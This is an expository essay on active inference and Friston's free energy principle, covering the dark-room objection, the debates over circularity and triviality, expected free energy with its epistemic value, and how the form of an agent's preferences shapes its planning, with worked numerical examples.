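# The dark-room problem and whether surprise-minimizing agents seek control

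## What it means to minimize surprise

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London began to develop in the 2000s. According to the theory, an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, perceives and acts so as to keep its observations unsurprising under its own model of the world. Researchers have used it to simulate eye movements, reading, navigation, addiction and hallucination, and *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists twenty areas of application.

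Active inference is unusual because it explains behavior without reward. Economists usually describe a decision-maker as maximizing utility, and in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Active inference uses the agent's expectations instead. On this view, an animal drinks because its model assigns a high probability to being hydrated and a low one to being dehydrated. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car must first back away from its goal to gather speed for the hill. Their simulated car solved the problem without any reward.

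### Surprise as a number

The surprise of an observation *o* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to it:

surprise = −ln P(o)

An observation has zero surprise if its probability under the model is 1, and its surprise rises as that probability falls. Surprise is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

A human body normally keeps itself near 37 degrees Celsius. Suppose, to use invented figures, that its model assigns a probability of 0.83 to a normal signal from its temperature sensors and 0.17 to a cold signal. The surprise of the normal signal is then −ln 0.83, or about 0.19 nats, and that of the cold signal is −ln 0.17, or about 1.77 nats.

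Surprise in this sense need not involve the experience of being surprised, which is better called "felt surprise". *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) notes that the word "surprise" has caused much confusion and uses "surprisal" instead. An event can have high surprisal without causing felt surprise. Any particular order of a well-shuffled deck of cards has a surprisal of about 156 nats, but nobody is surprised to see it. A patient whose doctor has warned her of a high fever may feel no surprise when it arrives, though a temperature of 40 degrees is very improbable under the model that regulates her body.

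Surprise is also relative to a model, so being out of water is highly improbable for a fish but ordinary for a cat.

Friston and colleagues argue that a living thing must keep its surprise low because it can survive in only a few of the states it could physically be in. A fish that spends its time in all sorts of places, including dry land, will soon die. The probabilities of a living thing's states must therefore be concentrated on a few states, which means that their entropy is low. Entropy is average surprise, so if one also assumes that the time an organism spends in each state matches the probability of that state, its surprise averaged over a lifetime must be low too.

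The argument supports keeping surprise low better than it supports keeping it as low as possible. A fish has to stay in the water, but it does not have to seek out the most probable spot in the pond. Much of the later dispute is about what justifies going from the first claim to the second.

### The generative model and free energy

An agent never observes the causes of its sensations directly. When its temperature sensors fire, it has to infer whether the body itself has cooled or a draught has reached only a patch of skin. Statisticians call such unobserved causes hidden states. A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations. It consists of a prior P(s), the probability of each hidden state before any evidence, and a likelihood P(o | s), the probability of each observation given that state.

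For the body in the example, suppose the prior probability is 0.9 that the core is warm and 0.1 that it is chilled, and that a cold signal has a probability of 0.1 if the core is warm and 0.8 if it is chilled. The overall probability of a cold signal is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

The sum is easy with two hidden states, but with thirty yes-or-no features of the surroundings it runs over more than a billion combinations, and a real environment has far more than thirty. A brain cannot add up that many terms, so it cannot calculate surprise directly. Friston's solution, taken from physics and machine learning, is to use free energy, a quantity that an agent can calculate and that is never lower than surprise.

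The trick is to bring in a provisional belief Q(s), a probability for each hidden state that the agent holds for now and can adjust. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, derive the bound in a few lines:

−ln P(o) = −ln Σ Q(s) · [P(o, s) / Q(s)]

≤ −Σ Q(s) · ln [P(o, s) / Q(s)] = F

The sums run over all hidden states, and P(o, s) is the prior times the likelihood. The first line only multiplies and divides by Q(s). The second uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and the minus sign turns this round. F is the free energy. Rearranged, it becomes

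F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Free energy is therefore surprise plus a penalty for holding the wrong belief, and the penalty vanishes when Q equals the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would give.

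A further rearrangement shows what a good belief has to balance:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σ Q(s) · ln P(o | s)

The first term is complexity, the distance the belief has moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is accuracy, which is high when the believed states make the observation probable. If the cold signal arrives and the body's belief stays at the prior, 10% for a chilled core, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and free energy is 2.09 nats. If the belief moves to certainty that the core is chilled, accuracy is as high as it can be, but complexity is 2.30 nats and free energy is 2.53, higher than if the belief had not changed. Bayes' rule puts the probability of a chilled core at 47%. At that belief, complexity is 0.45, the accuracy term adds 1.32, and free energy is 1.77 nats, exactly the surprise of the signal. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected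 Free Energy?*, compare the complexity term to the methods machine-learning engineers use to prevent overfitting, which is fitting a model too closely to the quirks of the latest data.

The free energy that an agent minimizes in active inference is a quantity of information, so lowering it does not mean using less physical energy. In thermodynamics, free energy is the energy of a system minus its temperature times its entropy, and it measures how much work one can extract from the system at constant temperature and volume. The free energy of active inference has a similar form, an energy-like term minus an entropy, and *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) traces the shared name to that resemblance.

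### Perception and action

An agent can reduce a mismatch between prediction and observation by revising its beliefs to fit the observation, or by acting on the world so that the next observation fits its beliefs. In active inference, the first is perception, the second is action, and both reduce the same quantity.

The chilled body shows why an agent needs both perception and action. Revising its belief lowered free energy from 2.09 to 1.77 nats. Perception can't lower it further, because free energy cannot fall below the surprise of the cold signal. If the body shivers or the person puts on a coat, the signal soon returns to normal and its surprise falls to 0.19 nats.

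An agent can also reduce surprise by learning, which here means slowly revising the probabilities in its model, but this can be dangerous. A body that learned to give a high probability to a temperature of 30 degrees would register little surprise as it died of cold. Some of its expectations therefore have to stay fixed whatever the evidence, and in active inference these fixed expectations serve as goals. Da Costa and colleagues write of an "optimism bias", meaning that the model scores the sensations the agent prefers as more likely than they would otherwise be. An agent's preference distribution is the set of probabilities it gives in advance to the observations it is set up to expect. A human being's preference distribution gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees, as *Active inference goes to school* notes in introducing the theory.

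Buckley and colleagues built a very simple agent that lets us watch the two processes separately. It moves along a line, where the temperature falls with distance from one point. It senses the local temperature and how fast that is changing, and it can set its own speed. Its model assumes that the temperature drifts to 4 degrees by itself. The real temperature at any spot never changes, but the researchers used this false assumption to give the agent a desire for 4 degrees.

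The agent started at 20 degrees and at first could not move. When it gave far more weight to its senses than to its model, it inferred the true temperature. When it gave both equal weight, its estimate settled between 20 and 4 degrees, matching neither the actual temperature nor the desired one. It was then allowed to move, and it travelled along the line until its sensors read 4 degrees, where sensation, belief and desire agreed. Free energy fell during the motionless phase and fell again once the agent could act.

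The more confidence an agent places in its senses, the more accurately it perceives the world. To make the world match its fixed expectation instead, it needs enough confidence in that expectation for a prediction to persist, despite contrary evidence, until it produces a movement.

An agent can also expect to move. Friston and colleagues gave a simulated agent a model in which it travels along a Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped path of a chaotic system. Nothing in its environment moved that way, and if left alone, the agent's state would have decayed to rest. Because the model predicted this motion with very high confidence, action kept pushing the agent along the path, even when the researchers added an outside force. With action switched off, the agent wandered around the resting point.

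### Three theories with overlapping names

Writers on this subject switch between "predictive processing", "the free energy principle" and "active inference", sometimes within a paragraph. These terms refer to claims of different scope, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

Predictive processing is a family of theories about the brain, which hold that the mind's basic task is to predict its sensory input and reduce the errors in those predictions. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who argued that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their likely causes. The mechanism came from engineering, where "predictive coding" began in the 1950s as a way to compress signals. If a sender and receiver share a prediction, the sender only has to transmit the errors. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026)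 traces the idea into neuroscience, first to the retina in the 1980s and then to the cortex. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford proposed that higher areas of the cortex send down a reconstruction of what the lower areas should be registering, and that the lower areas send back only the features the reconstruction missed. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this proposal into an influential model of the visual cortex a few years later. The philosopher Andy Clark popularized the term "predictive processing" in 2013. According to Friston and Parr, he wanted a term that made room for action and did not commit him to the free energy principle.

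The free energy principle holds that whatever persists, living or not, can be described as minimizing free energy. Its mathematics goes back to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel introduced in 1995. One pathway in the network infers the hidden causes of an input, another generates inputs from causes, and the network learns by lowering free energy. Friston applied free energy to the responses of the cortex in 2005. A year later, he published *A Free Energy Principle for the Brain* with James Kilner and Lee Harrison, which treats perception as only one aspect of how a system behaves when it conforms to the principle. Friston and Parr have since extended the description to anything that has characteristic states.

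The free energy principle is hard to test because it is so general. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), an exposition by supporters, compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a ball's path but doesn't explain how to throw one. On this view, the free energy principle is a general description of things that meet a certain definition, and as mathematics it is not falsifiable. This is a fair defence, but the principle makes no prediction about where any particular creature will go until somebody specifies a generative model.

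Active inference is a theory of action in which an agent picks the actions it expects to keep its free energy low. Anyone who writes down a model and a preference distribution can simulate it. It comes partly from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control, whose standard example is a thermostat. The 2006 paper already gave action and perception a single objective, and by 2009 Friston and colleagues were using the name for working simulations. *A tale of two densities* argues that readers keep confusing active inference with predictive processing, and so mistake a theory of what whole organisms do for one about what goes on in the head.

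The actions in these early simulations were modest. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* gives a more everyday example, in which a woman sitting comfortably at home does not expect an intruder in her kitchen, so she locks the door. By locking it, she changes her surroundings slightly so that her prediction comes true.

If an agent seeks only low surprise, it is not obvious why it would stay in a house with a door. A dark, empty room where nothing happens would seem easier to predict. If something does keep the agent out in the world, would it only lock its door, or would it also try to control the fence, the street and anyone who might come up the path?

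## The dark-room objection and the first answer, 2009 to 2012

Friston and colleagues reported an early version of the objection in their 2009 paper on the mountain car. When their friends first heard that an agent minimizes surprise, they invariably replied that they should then close their eyes or "head for a dark room and stay there".

*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) finds an earlier version of the underlying worry in Freud, who in 1895 adopted the idea that the mind works to keep its own excitation down, and then had to add a "reality principle" to deal with much the same difficulty. In a footnote to *On the computational architecture of the neocortex*, Mumford (1992) remarked that the cortex is in some sense trying to reach perfect prediction. He likened perfect prediction to Nirvana, a state in which "new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness".

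Perfect prediction is a harmless goal in a theory of perception, because the brain still has to predict whatever input the eyes receive. Active inference gives action the same goal. An animal that can choose its input could then choose a signal that never changes, since that is the easiest kind to predict.

The 2009 paper invited this reading because Friston and colleagues wanted action to keep the entropy of sensory signals low, and a signal that never varies has zero entropy. They conceded that their friends were right in one sense, since the advice is a good description of going to bed. But anyone who stays in bed eventually becomes dehydrated or runs low on blood sugar, and these are surprising states. The world has no stable resting point where an agent could remain undisturbed, so it can at best keep its surprise low while things change.

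Closing one's eyes fails for a different reason. An animal that shut out the world would receive a steady signal while its body drifted into danger, so low sensory entropy does not guarantee low entropy in the animal's actual condition. The inequality linking the two in the 2009 paper has an extra term for how strongly the senses respond to changes in that condition. Friston and colleagues set this term aside by assuming that natural selection gives animals senses that pick up as much as possible.

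The reply about thirst works well against a bare room, but it gives no reason to leave a dark room with food, water and a heater. It also assumes that dehydration is surprising, which is true only if the agent's model gives dehydration a low probability. The reply therefore depended on the model, and the critics soon asked where the model comes from.

### The charge of circularity

Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, raised this question in a short comment on Friston's work, *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010). To calculate free energy, an agent needs a set of possible causes for its sensations, and Thornton pointed out that Friston's framework has no rule for deciding what belongs in the set. Sensory input can't determine the set, because any pattern of stimulation has many possible causes. Thornton found it circular to say that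 an agent gets the right set by matching its internal structure to the structure of its environment, because the agent could form the matching structure only if it already had it. He also doubted that free energy explained anything that surprise did not.

In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, Friston (2010) convincingly answered the doubt about free energy by pointing out that an agent can calculate it, unlike surprise. He answered the circularity objection by arguing that several processes shape the model at different speeds. Learning adjusts and prunes the connections in a brain until they reflect the causes of its sensations, and natural selection shapes the model's basic form over many generations.

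The circularity disappears for any single animal, because each animal inherits a starting model and improves it. But this gives no way to predict which model a given animal will have, and so no way to predict whether the animal will stay in the room.

### Thornton's dilemma

Two years later, Friston and Thornton debated the problem with Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). The paper is a conversation modeled on the prologue to Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

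Thornton imagines turning up for a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He can remove the surprise by deciding that he has come to an athletics meeting. But he was surprised only because he expected a football match. Surprise reduction cannot explain how he came to expect one, because without that expectation he would have had no surprise to reduce.

If the agent has no such ideas and only counts how often it receives each kind of raw signal, its surprise depends on the data alone. It can then best reduce its surprise by blocking out its senses, or by going to the least stimulating place nearby and staying still.

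Thornton concludes that the principle has a problem whether or not agents have a model. If agents may have any model, every behavior reduces surprise under some model, so the principle is true by definition. If they have no model, the principle makes a real prediction, which is that animals will behave very stupidly.

### Surprise under a model

Friston accepts that surprise depends on a model and makes this his answer. Thornton's agent without a model minimizes the entropy of its raw signal:

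H(s) = −Σ P(s) · ln P(s)

Here P(s) is how often the signal *s* actually occurs. The free energy principle concerns average surprise under the agent's own model *m*, which Friston writes as H(s | m). It weights the same frequencies by the probabilities that the model gives:

average surprise = −Σ P(s) · ln P(s | m)

Average surprise equals the entropy of the signal plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual frequencies from the model's probabilities. A dark room reduces the entropy to zero, but the divergence may be large if the model does not expect darkness.

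An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Two agents can observe only light or darkness. The daylight agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.1, and the cave agent's model gives it 0.99. Each can stay in a room that is always dark or live outside, where it is dark a tenth of the time.

| | Dark room | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the signal | 0 | 0.325 |
| Average surprise of the daylight agent | 2.303 | 0.325 |
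| Average surprise of the cave agent | 0.010 | 4.15 |

In the dark room, the daylight agent's surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats, at every observation. Outside, its surprise is 2.303 nats a tenth of the time and −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, the rest of the time. That averages 0.325 nats, so the agent does better outside, even though the signal there is less regular. The cave agent's surprise is −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats, in the dark and −ln 0.01, or 4.605 nats, in the light, so it should stay in the dark.

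The answer therefore shows that minimizing surprise need not lead an agent to seek darkness, but it does not explain why an agent would want variety. If the daylight agent could find a windowless room with the lamp always on, its surprise would be 0.105 nats at every observation, a third of its average outdoors, so an agent this simple would leave the dark room and stay in the bright one.

Friston avoids this problem by putting change into the model. An agent that has to avoid surprises in a changing world needs a model that predicts it will wander through changing sensations. Suppose the daylight agent's model also covered sequences, and gave a probability of 0.8 to switching between light and darkness at each step. Constant light would then produce a surprise of −ln 0.2, or 1.609 nats, at every step, while regular alternation would produce only 0.223. The agent would leave the bright room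 too, but only because a designer or evolution had built the 0.8 into its model.

### Cave animals and a deliberate tautology

Friston accepts that some animals belong in dark rooms. Troglophiles, animals that live in caves, have evolved to model and move around in such places, so darkness has low surprise for them. On his account, a dark room suits an agent if and only if evolution or the development of its nervous system has fitted it to live there. He uses "model" very broadly to include the body, so an eye's sensitivity to certain wavelengths counts as an assumption about the light the animal will meet.

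Friston, Thornton and Clark all recognize that this comes close to claiming that dark-room agents exist wherever they can exist. Friston says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to natural selection, in which a creature exists because it is fit and is called fit because it exists. In his view, the free energy principle likewise describes the living things that exist but gives no method for making one.

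The comparison with fitness helps him less than it seems to. Biologists can avoid circular explanations by first measuring a trait, such as the depth of a finch's beak, and using it to predict which birds will survive a drought. Doing the same with surprise would require finding out what an animal expects without looking at where it goes. Otherwise, the claim that the animal leaves the room because it expects light is based on the fact that it left.

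Sims reports that Jakob Hohwy defends the principle by comparing it to natural selection, whose link to biological function is also partly a matter of definition, though almost nobody doubts that natural selection is a real causal process. Colin Klein objects that a tautology may give us a reason to believe something but cannot explain why it happens. He reads the principle as an idealization like the frictionless plane, which is literally false but still useful for framing hypotheses.

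When Clark presses him, Friston agrees it is a truism that agents are often in the states they find unsurprising, but says the free energy principle explains how living things bring this about. On his account, they minimize free energy, which requires them to infer the causes of their sensations. He offers this as a simple explanation of why animals perceive at all. Thornton replies that if reducing surprise prolongs life, the particular method of bounding surprise is irrelevant. In a 2013 blog post, *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that organisms keep themselves within their normal range, but argues that the mechanisms that do this need not involve free energy.

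### Four robots at a football match

Thornton's best argument in the dialogue is a thought experiment about four camera robots, which he calls cambots, that film a football match. All four minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture.

The robot MIN1 bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. Pink is an unlikely color for anything in a stadium, so the robot moves to get a sharper view of the pink blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, under which a picture made of blobs is ordinary, so it does nothing. MIN3 treats plain, untextured color as improbable, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, the least surprising sight it could find. MIN4 understands football and the world much as people do, so it recognizes a pink elephant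 in the middle of the pitch and flees.

MIN3 has in effect found its own dark room. Thornton argues that one could keep inventing such robots indefinitely, so "reduce surprise" rules out hardly any behavior until someone says how the agent assigns probabilities.

Clark thinks this exaggerates the freedom. If the robots had to survive and reproduce, or if a designer kept only the useful ones, most of these ways of measuring surprise would soon disappear. But selection needs a job for the robots to do and a period over which to judge them, and Clark does not see how free energy supplies either. Friston answers that the job is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He adds that each environment has a single model with the lowest average free energy, and that this model is the environment's optimal inhabitant.

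Clark asks which of the many animals in a wood this would be. Friston replies that one could in principle rank them by their average surprise.

This is the weakest part of Friston's case, as the earlier illustration shows. The cave agent has an average surprise of 0.010 nats and the daylight agent has 0.325, but average surprise doesn't measure which of them eats better or leaves more offspring. Friston limits the comparison to one environment at a time. Animals can move, however, and over many generations a whole lineage can move into a cave. If selection favored only low average surprise, it would be hard to explain why any lineage stayed outside, and the dark-room objection would apply to evolution instead of to the individual animal. Presumably lineages stay outside because there is more to eat there, which is a fact about ecology that one has to add to the principle.

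Clark's worry is milder than Thornton's. He accepts that minimizing surprise constrains every creature, but he finds the account "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits an enormous range of bodies, habits and minds. Much of what is distinctive about the human mind may come from accidents of evolution and culture that happened to be compatible with low free energy. Clark therefore treats how much the principle explains as an empirical question, and he does not think Friston's mathematics has settled it.

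### Three problems under one name

Sims later sorted the dispute into three problems. The "negative problem" is why an agent that minimizes surprise does not try to eliminate all stimulation. The "positive problem" is how such an agent could play, explore or seize an unexpected opportunity. The "problem of triviality" is whether a theory that can accommodate any behavior still makes a claim about the world.

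Friston's answer solves the negative problem. The objection assumes that every stimulus is at least slightly surprising, so that having none would be best, but this is false of any model that expects daylight and noise. The objection also overlooks signals from inside the animal's body. As Sims points out, an animal in a perfectly dark and silent room would soon feel hungry and thirsty. Supporters could also answer the objection by admitting that some behavior, such as habits learned by trial and error from reward, does not serve to minimize surprise. They are reluctant to do so because many of them were drawn to the theory by its single explanation of perception and action.

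In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues call the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They are right about the negative problem, since withdrawal does not follow from the principle alone. Critics still raise the objection in its original form. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room, and that perception and action must therefore have some further purpose. A 2026 review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him with Friston's 2012 reply that surprise is always relative to a model.

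The positive problem is harder. Sims takes two examples from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. In 2012 they asked whether a woman who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth is so improbable for her, and whether a wolf that finds a glut of deer should eat only its usual amount. Sims answers that agents have expectations at different levels. The woman may not expect to be rich, but at a deeper level she expects to be fed and to have resources, so she takes the ticket.

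This is plausible, but if she had torn up the ticket, one could just as easily have said she had a deep expectation of staying poor. The reply to the positive problem therefore raises the problem of triviality, unless there is some independent way to find out what the deep expectations are.

### Where the expectations come from

An animal could learn some deep expectations. Any creature that handles objects, for example, can discover that two solid things never occupy the same place. Sims argues that a cave animal's attraction to darkness must instead be innate, because it is peculiar to the species, whereas the regularities of the environment are available for every species to learn. This raises the question of what keeps the attraction fixed when prediction errors revise other expectations.

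Sims suggests that the body itself can hold an expectation, citing cyanobacteria, microbes that photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen by night. The two processes are chemically incompatible, so a built-in clock of roughly 24 hours keeps them apart, and it runs even without outside signals. If the cell is photosynthesizing when the clock indicates night, the resulting phosphate acts on a protein in the clock and resets it. One can read the clock's rhythm as the expectation and the phosphate as the prediction error, even though the cell has no nervous system. The example shows how chemistry could hold an expectation, but a clock that resets is easier to explain than a goal that must never change.

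Friston's general answer is that evolution supplies the expectations. Evolution surely shaped them, but the details are uncertain. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats it as an unconfirmed hypothesis that humans left their dark rooms because leaving helped them survive.

Schwarz argues that if evolution gave animals expectations that simply reflect how often their kind is found in each state, those expectations would be bad guides to action. Many insects have thousands of offspring, almost all of which die very young, yet the young do not try to die. Mating may be extremely rare in a species, yet individuals go to great lengths for it. Evolution favors animals that seek what promotes their fitness, whether or not it is common. Expectations that favored the same things would produce the right behavior, but they would look very much like desires, an objection that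 later critics raised against the whole theory.

None of this explains why an agent would seek out something it has never encountered. Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat that as a separate question from the dark room, and it was still open when the dialogue ended. Friston closed by listing what he hoped to explain by minimizing free energy alone, including planning and exploration. He said he would be surprised if plausible accounts had not appeared within a few years, and that in that case he would look for a better model.

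## Planning ahead and the value of information, 2012 to 2017

Three years after the dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston and his colleagues published *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), in which an agent scores whole plans before it acts. The score, called expected free energy, gives the agent a reason to seek information, which an agent that only avoids surprise seems to lack.

### Why the present moment is not enough

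Free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs fit an observation that has already arrived. When the agent plans, the observations have not arrived, so its beliefs have nothing to fit yet. Revising beliefs doesn't help either, because beliefs cannot change outcomes, as *Deep temporal models and active inference* points out.

An agent that always takes whichever action makes its next observation least surprising may act too late. Suppose a thirsty animal is resting in the shade at the edge of a hot plain, with water on the far side. If it stays, it will observe more shade, which is ordinary for it, whereas setting off would expose it to unusual, scorching heat. An animal that looked only one moment ahead would stay until its thirst became more surprising than the heat, and by then it might be too weak to cross.

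Planning is harder still when the agent doesn't know what state the world is in. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, give the example of an owl hunting a field mouse. The owl can fly straight at the mouse only if it knows where the mouse is. Otherwise its best first move is to fly up to a vantage point, even though there is no food there. Many conventional methods give each state of the world a value and choose actions that lead to the most valuable state nearby. These methods cannot recommend the vantage point, because its value depends on what the owl knows as well as on where things are.

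### Scoring a plan

To score a plan π, the agent runs its generative model forward. It predicts the hidden states that the plan would bring about, Q(s | π), and the observations that those states would produce, Q(o | π). For each possible observation, it also works out what it would believe after making it, Q(s | o, π). If C(o) is the preference distribution, the expected free energy of one future step is

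G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) · ln C(o) − Σ Q(o | π) · D[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]

where both sums run over the possible observations and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score of a longer plan is usually the sum of the scores of its steps, and lower scores are better.

The first sum is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its preferences. Its negative is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high if the plan leads to observations that the preference distribution makes probable. The second sum is the plan's epistemic value, the average distance the agent's beliefs would move in response to what it observed. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) write the same formula with the signs reversed in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, so that a plan's quality is its pragmatic value plus its epistemic value.

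*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* illustrates epistemic value with a driver who wants to overtake. She doesn't know whether another car is coming up in the next lane. Checking the mirror doesn't bring her closer to her destination, but it will change what she believes, which may let her overtake safely.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes an agent that draws a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G), so it does not always take the plan with the lowest score. It carries out only the first move, then scores its options again using what it has observed. Friston's version multiplies G by a number called precision. The higher the precision, the more reliably the agent picks the best plan.

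### Risk and ambiguity

One can also split the same score in a different way:

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) · H[P(o | s)]

The first term is risk, the distance between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second is ambiguity. H is entropy, so H[P(o | s)] is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

The two versions agree because of a standard fact about information. What an observation can teach the agent about the hidden state equals its total uncertainty about the observation, minus the part of that uncertainty that has nothing to do with not knowing the state:

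epistemic value = H[Q(o | π)] − Σ Q(s | π) · H[P(o | s)]

If we put this into the first formula, the last part becomes the ambiguity term. What remains is

−Σ Q(o | π) · ln C(o) − H[Q(o | π)]

Since −H[Q(o | π)] equals Σ Q(o | π) · ln Q(o | π), this remainder is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, which is risk. The derivation assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If it uses an approximation, the two versions can differ slightly.

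The identity also explains why an agent that values information would not watch random static. If a screen shows a new fair coin toss every second, the agent's uncertainty about the next toss is 0.693 nats. Knowing everything about the screen would not reduce that uncertainty, so the epistemic value is zero.

In their 2016 paper, Friston and colleagues consider an agent with no preferences, meaning that C gives every observation the same probability. Such an agent avoids observations that tell it nothing, such as those it would get by closing its eyes, and places where observations are hard to interpret, such as a noisy restaurant. Under expected free energy, a dark room is therefore among the worst places for an agent without goals, which reverses the advice that Friston's friends gave in 2009.

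Although the theory is about avoiding surprise, it now rewards observations that the agent cannot predict. Supporters argue that such observations leave the agent less uncertain later. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a commentary on Friston's paper, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that the extra term can act as a bonus for exploration under certain conditions, but they offer another reading in which it represents the cost of processing information. Researchers later disputed whether the term follows from the free energy principle at all.

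### What the agent prefers

The preference distribution usually ranges over observations, such as the taste of food or a normal reading from the temperature sensors. Da Costa and colleagues note that it can also range over hidden states, in which case the agent prefers to be in a particular place or condition, whatever its senses register. If the agent can observe the state directly, the choice makes no difference.

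In nearly all simulations, the programmer supplies this distribution. Van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the agent has it from the start, and they keep it separate from the generative model, which the agent revises as it learns. Other writers build the preferences into the model as a bias. According to *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, the goal of such an agent is not necessarily to represent the world accurately.

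Separating preferences from predictions answers Schwarz's complaint about insects. A young insect can now accurately predict that it will probably die, while its preference distribution gives death almost no probability. But the insect then has two sets of probabilities for the same events, and evidence changes only one of them. Friston's answer to the dark-room objection relied heavily on the word "expect", which can now refer to either set.

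The logarithms of the preferences serve as utilities. In the 2016 paper, a reward has a log preference of 3, a missed reward −3, and everything else 0, so the agent expects a reward about 20 times (e³) as strongly as a neutral outcome. Only the differences between log preferences matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes every plan's score equally.

Log preferences and information are both measured in nats, so an agent can weigh one directly against the other. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true provides ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, of information. This exactly offsets the lower log preference for an observation that is half as probable under the agent's preferences. In reinforcement learning, engineers who want a program to explore usually add a bonus for exploration and have to choose its size. Expected free energy fixes the weight of information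 relative to log preferences, though whoever writes the preferences can still change the balance by making them stronger or weaker.

One can turn any list of rewards into a preference distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. They observe that large-scale applications often take the reward from a standard reinforcement-learning task and treat it as an observation that the agent prefers. I think they are right about the design problem, because someone has to decide what the agent should want in either case. Active inference adds the epistemic term and a tendency to match the whole preferred distribution instead of always pursuing its most probable outcome.

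### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues also found that researchers had hardly studied how the form of an agent's preferences affects its behavior. In December 2025 they published a comparison of four forms. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each move would take them. Each episode allowed four moves, which made 256 plans possible, and only six of these led to the goal.

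The four kinds of agent differed in whether their preferences were hard or soft and whether they used shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it out, giving more to squares nearer the goal. With shaping, the agent has a different preference for each time step, so that the preferences mark out a route. Without shaping, it prefers the final goal at every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

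| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Soft, unshaped | Slow, with a sharp drop in success around episode 50; afterwards at least 60% succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

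Unsurprisingly, agents with a marked route did best. But they learned less about how their moves worked than the unshaped agents, which eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they did not test this. With ten agents of each kind on nine squares, the small difference between hard and soft unshaped preferences doesn't mean much.

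The unshaped agents made mistakes because they often gave better scores to plans that failed than to plans that worked. They had rarely tried the failing plans and did not know where they led, so their predictions for those plans were spread out. A spread-out prediction diverges less from a peaked preference than a prediction with its peak in a different place.

As an invented example, suppose the agent's preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A step that the agent is certain will land on a wrong square has a risk of −ln 0.01, or 4.605 nats. A plan the agent knows to work passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal, so its total risk is 13.9 nats. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads and gives each square a probability of one ninth, the risk is only 1.906 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The agent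 therefore prefers the untried plan, even though it already knows how to reach the goal.

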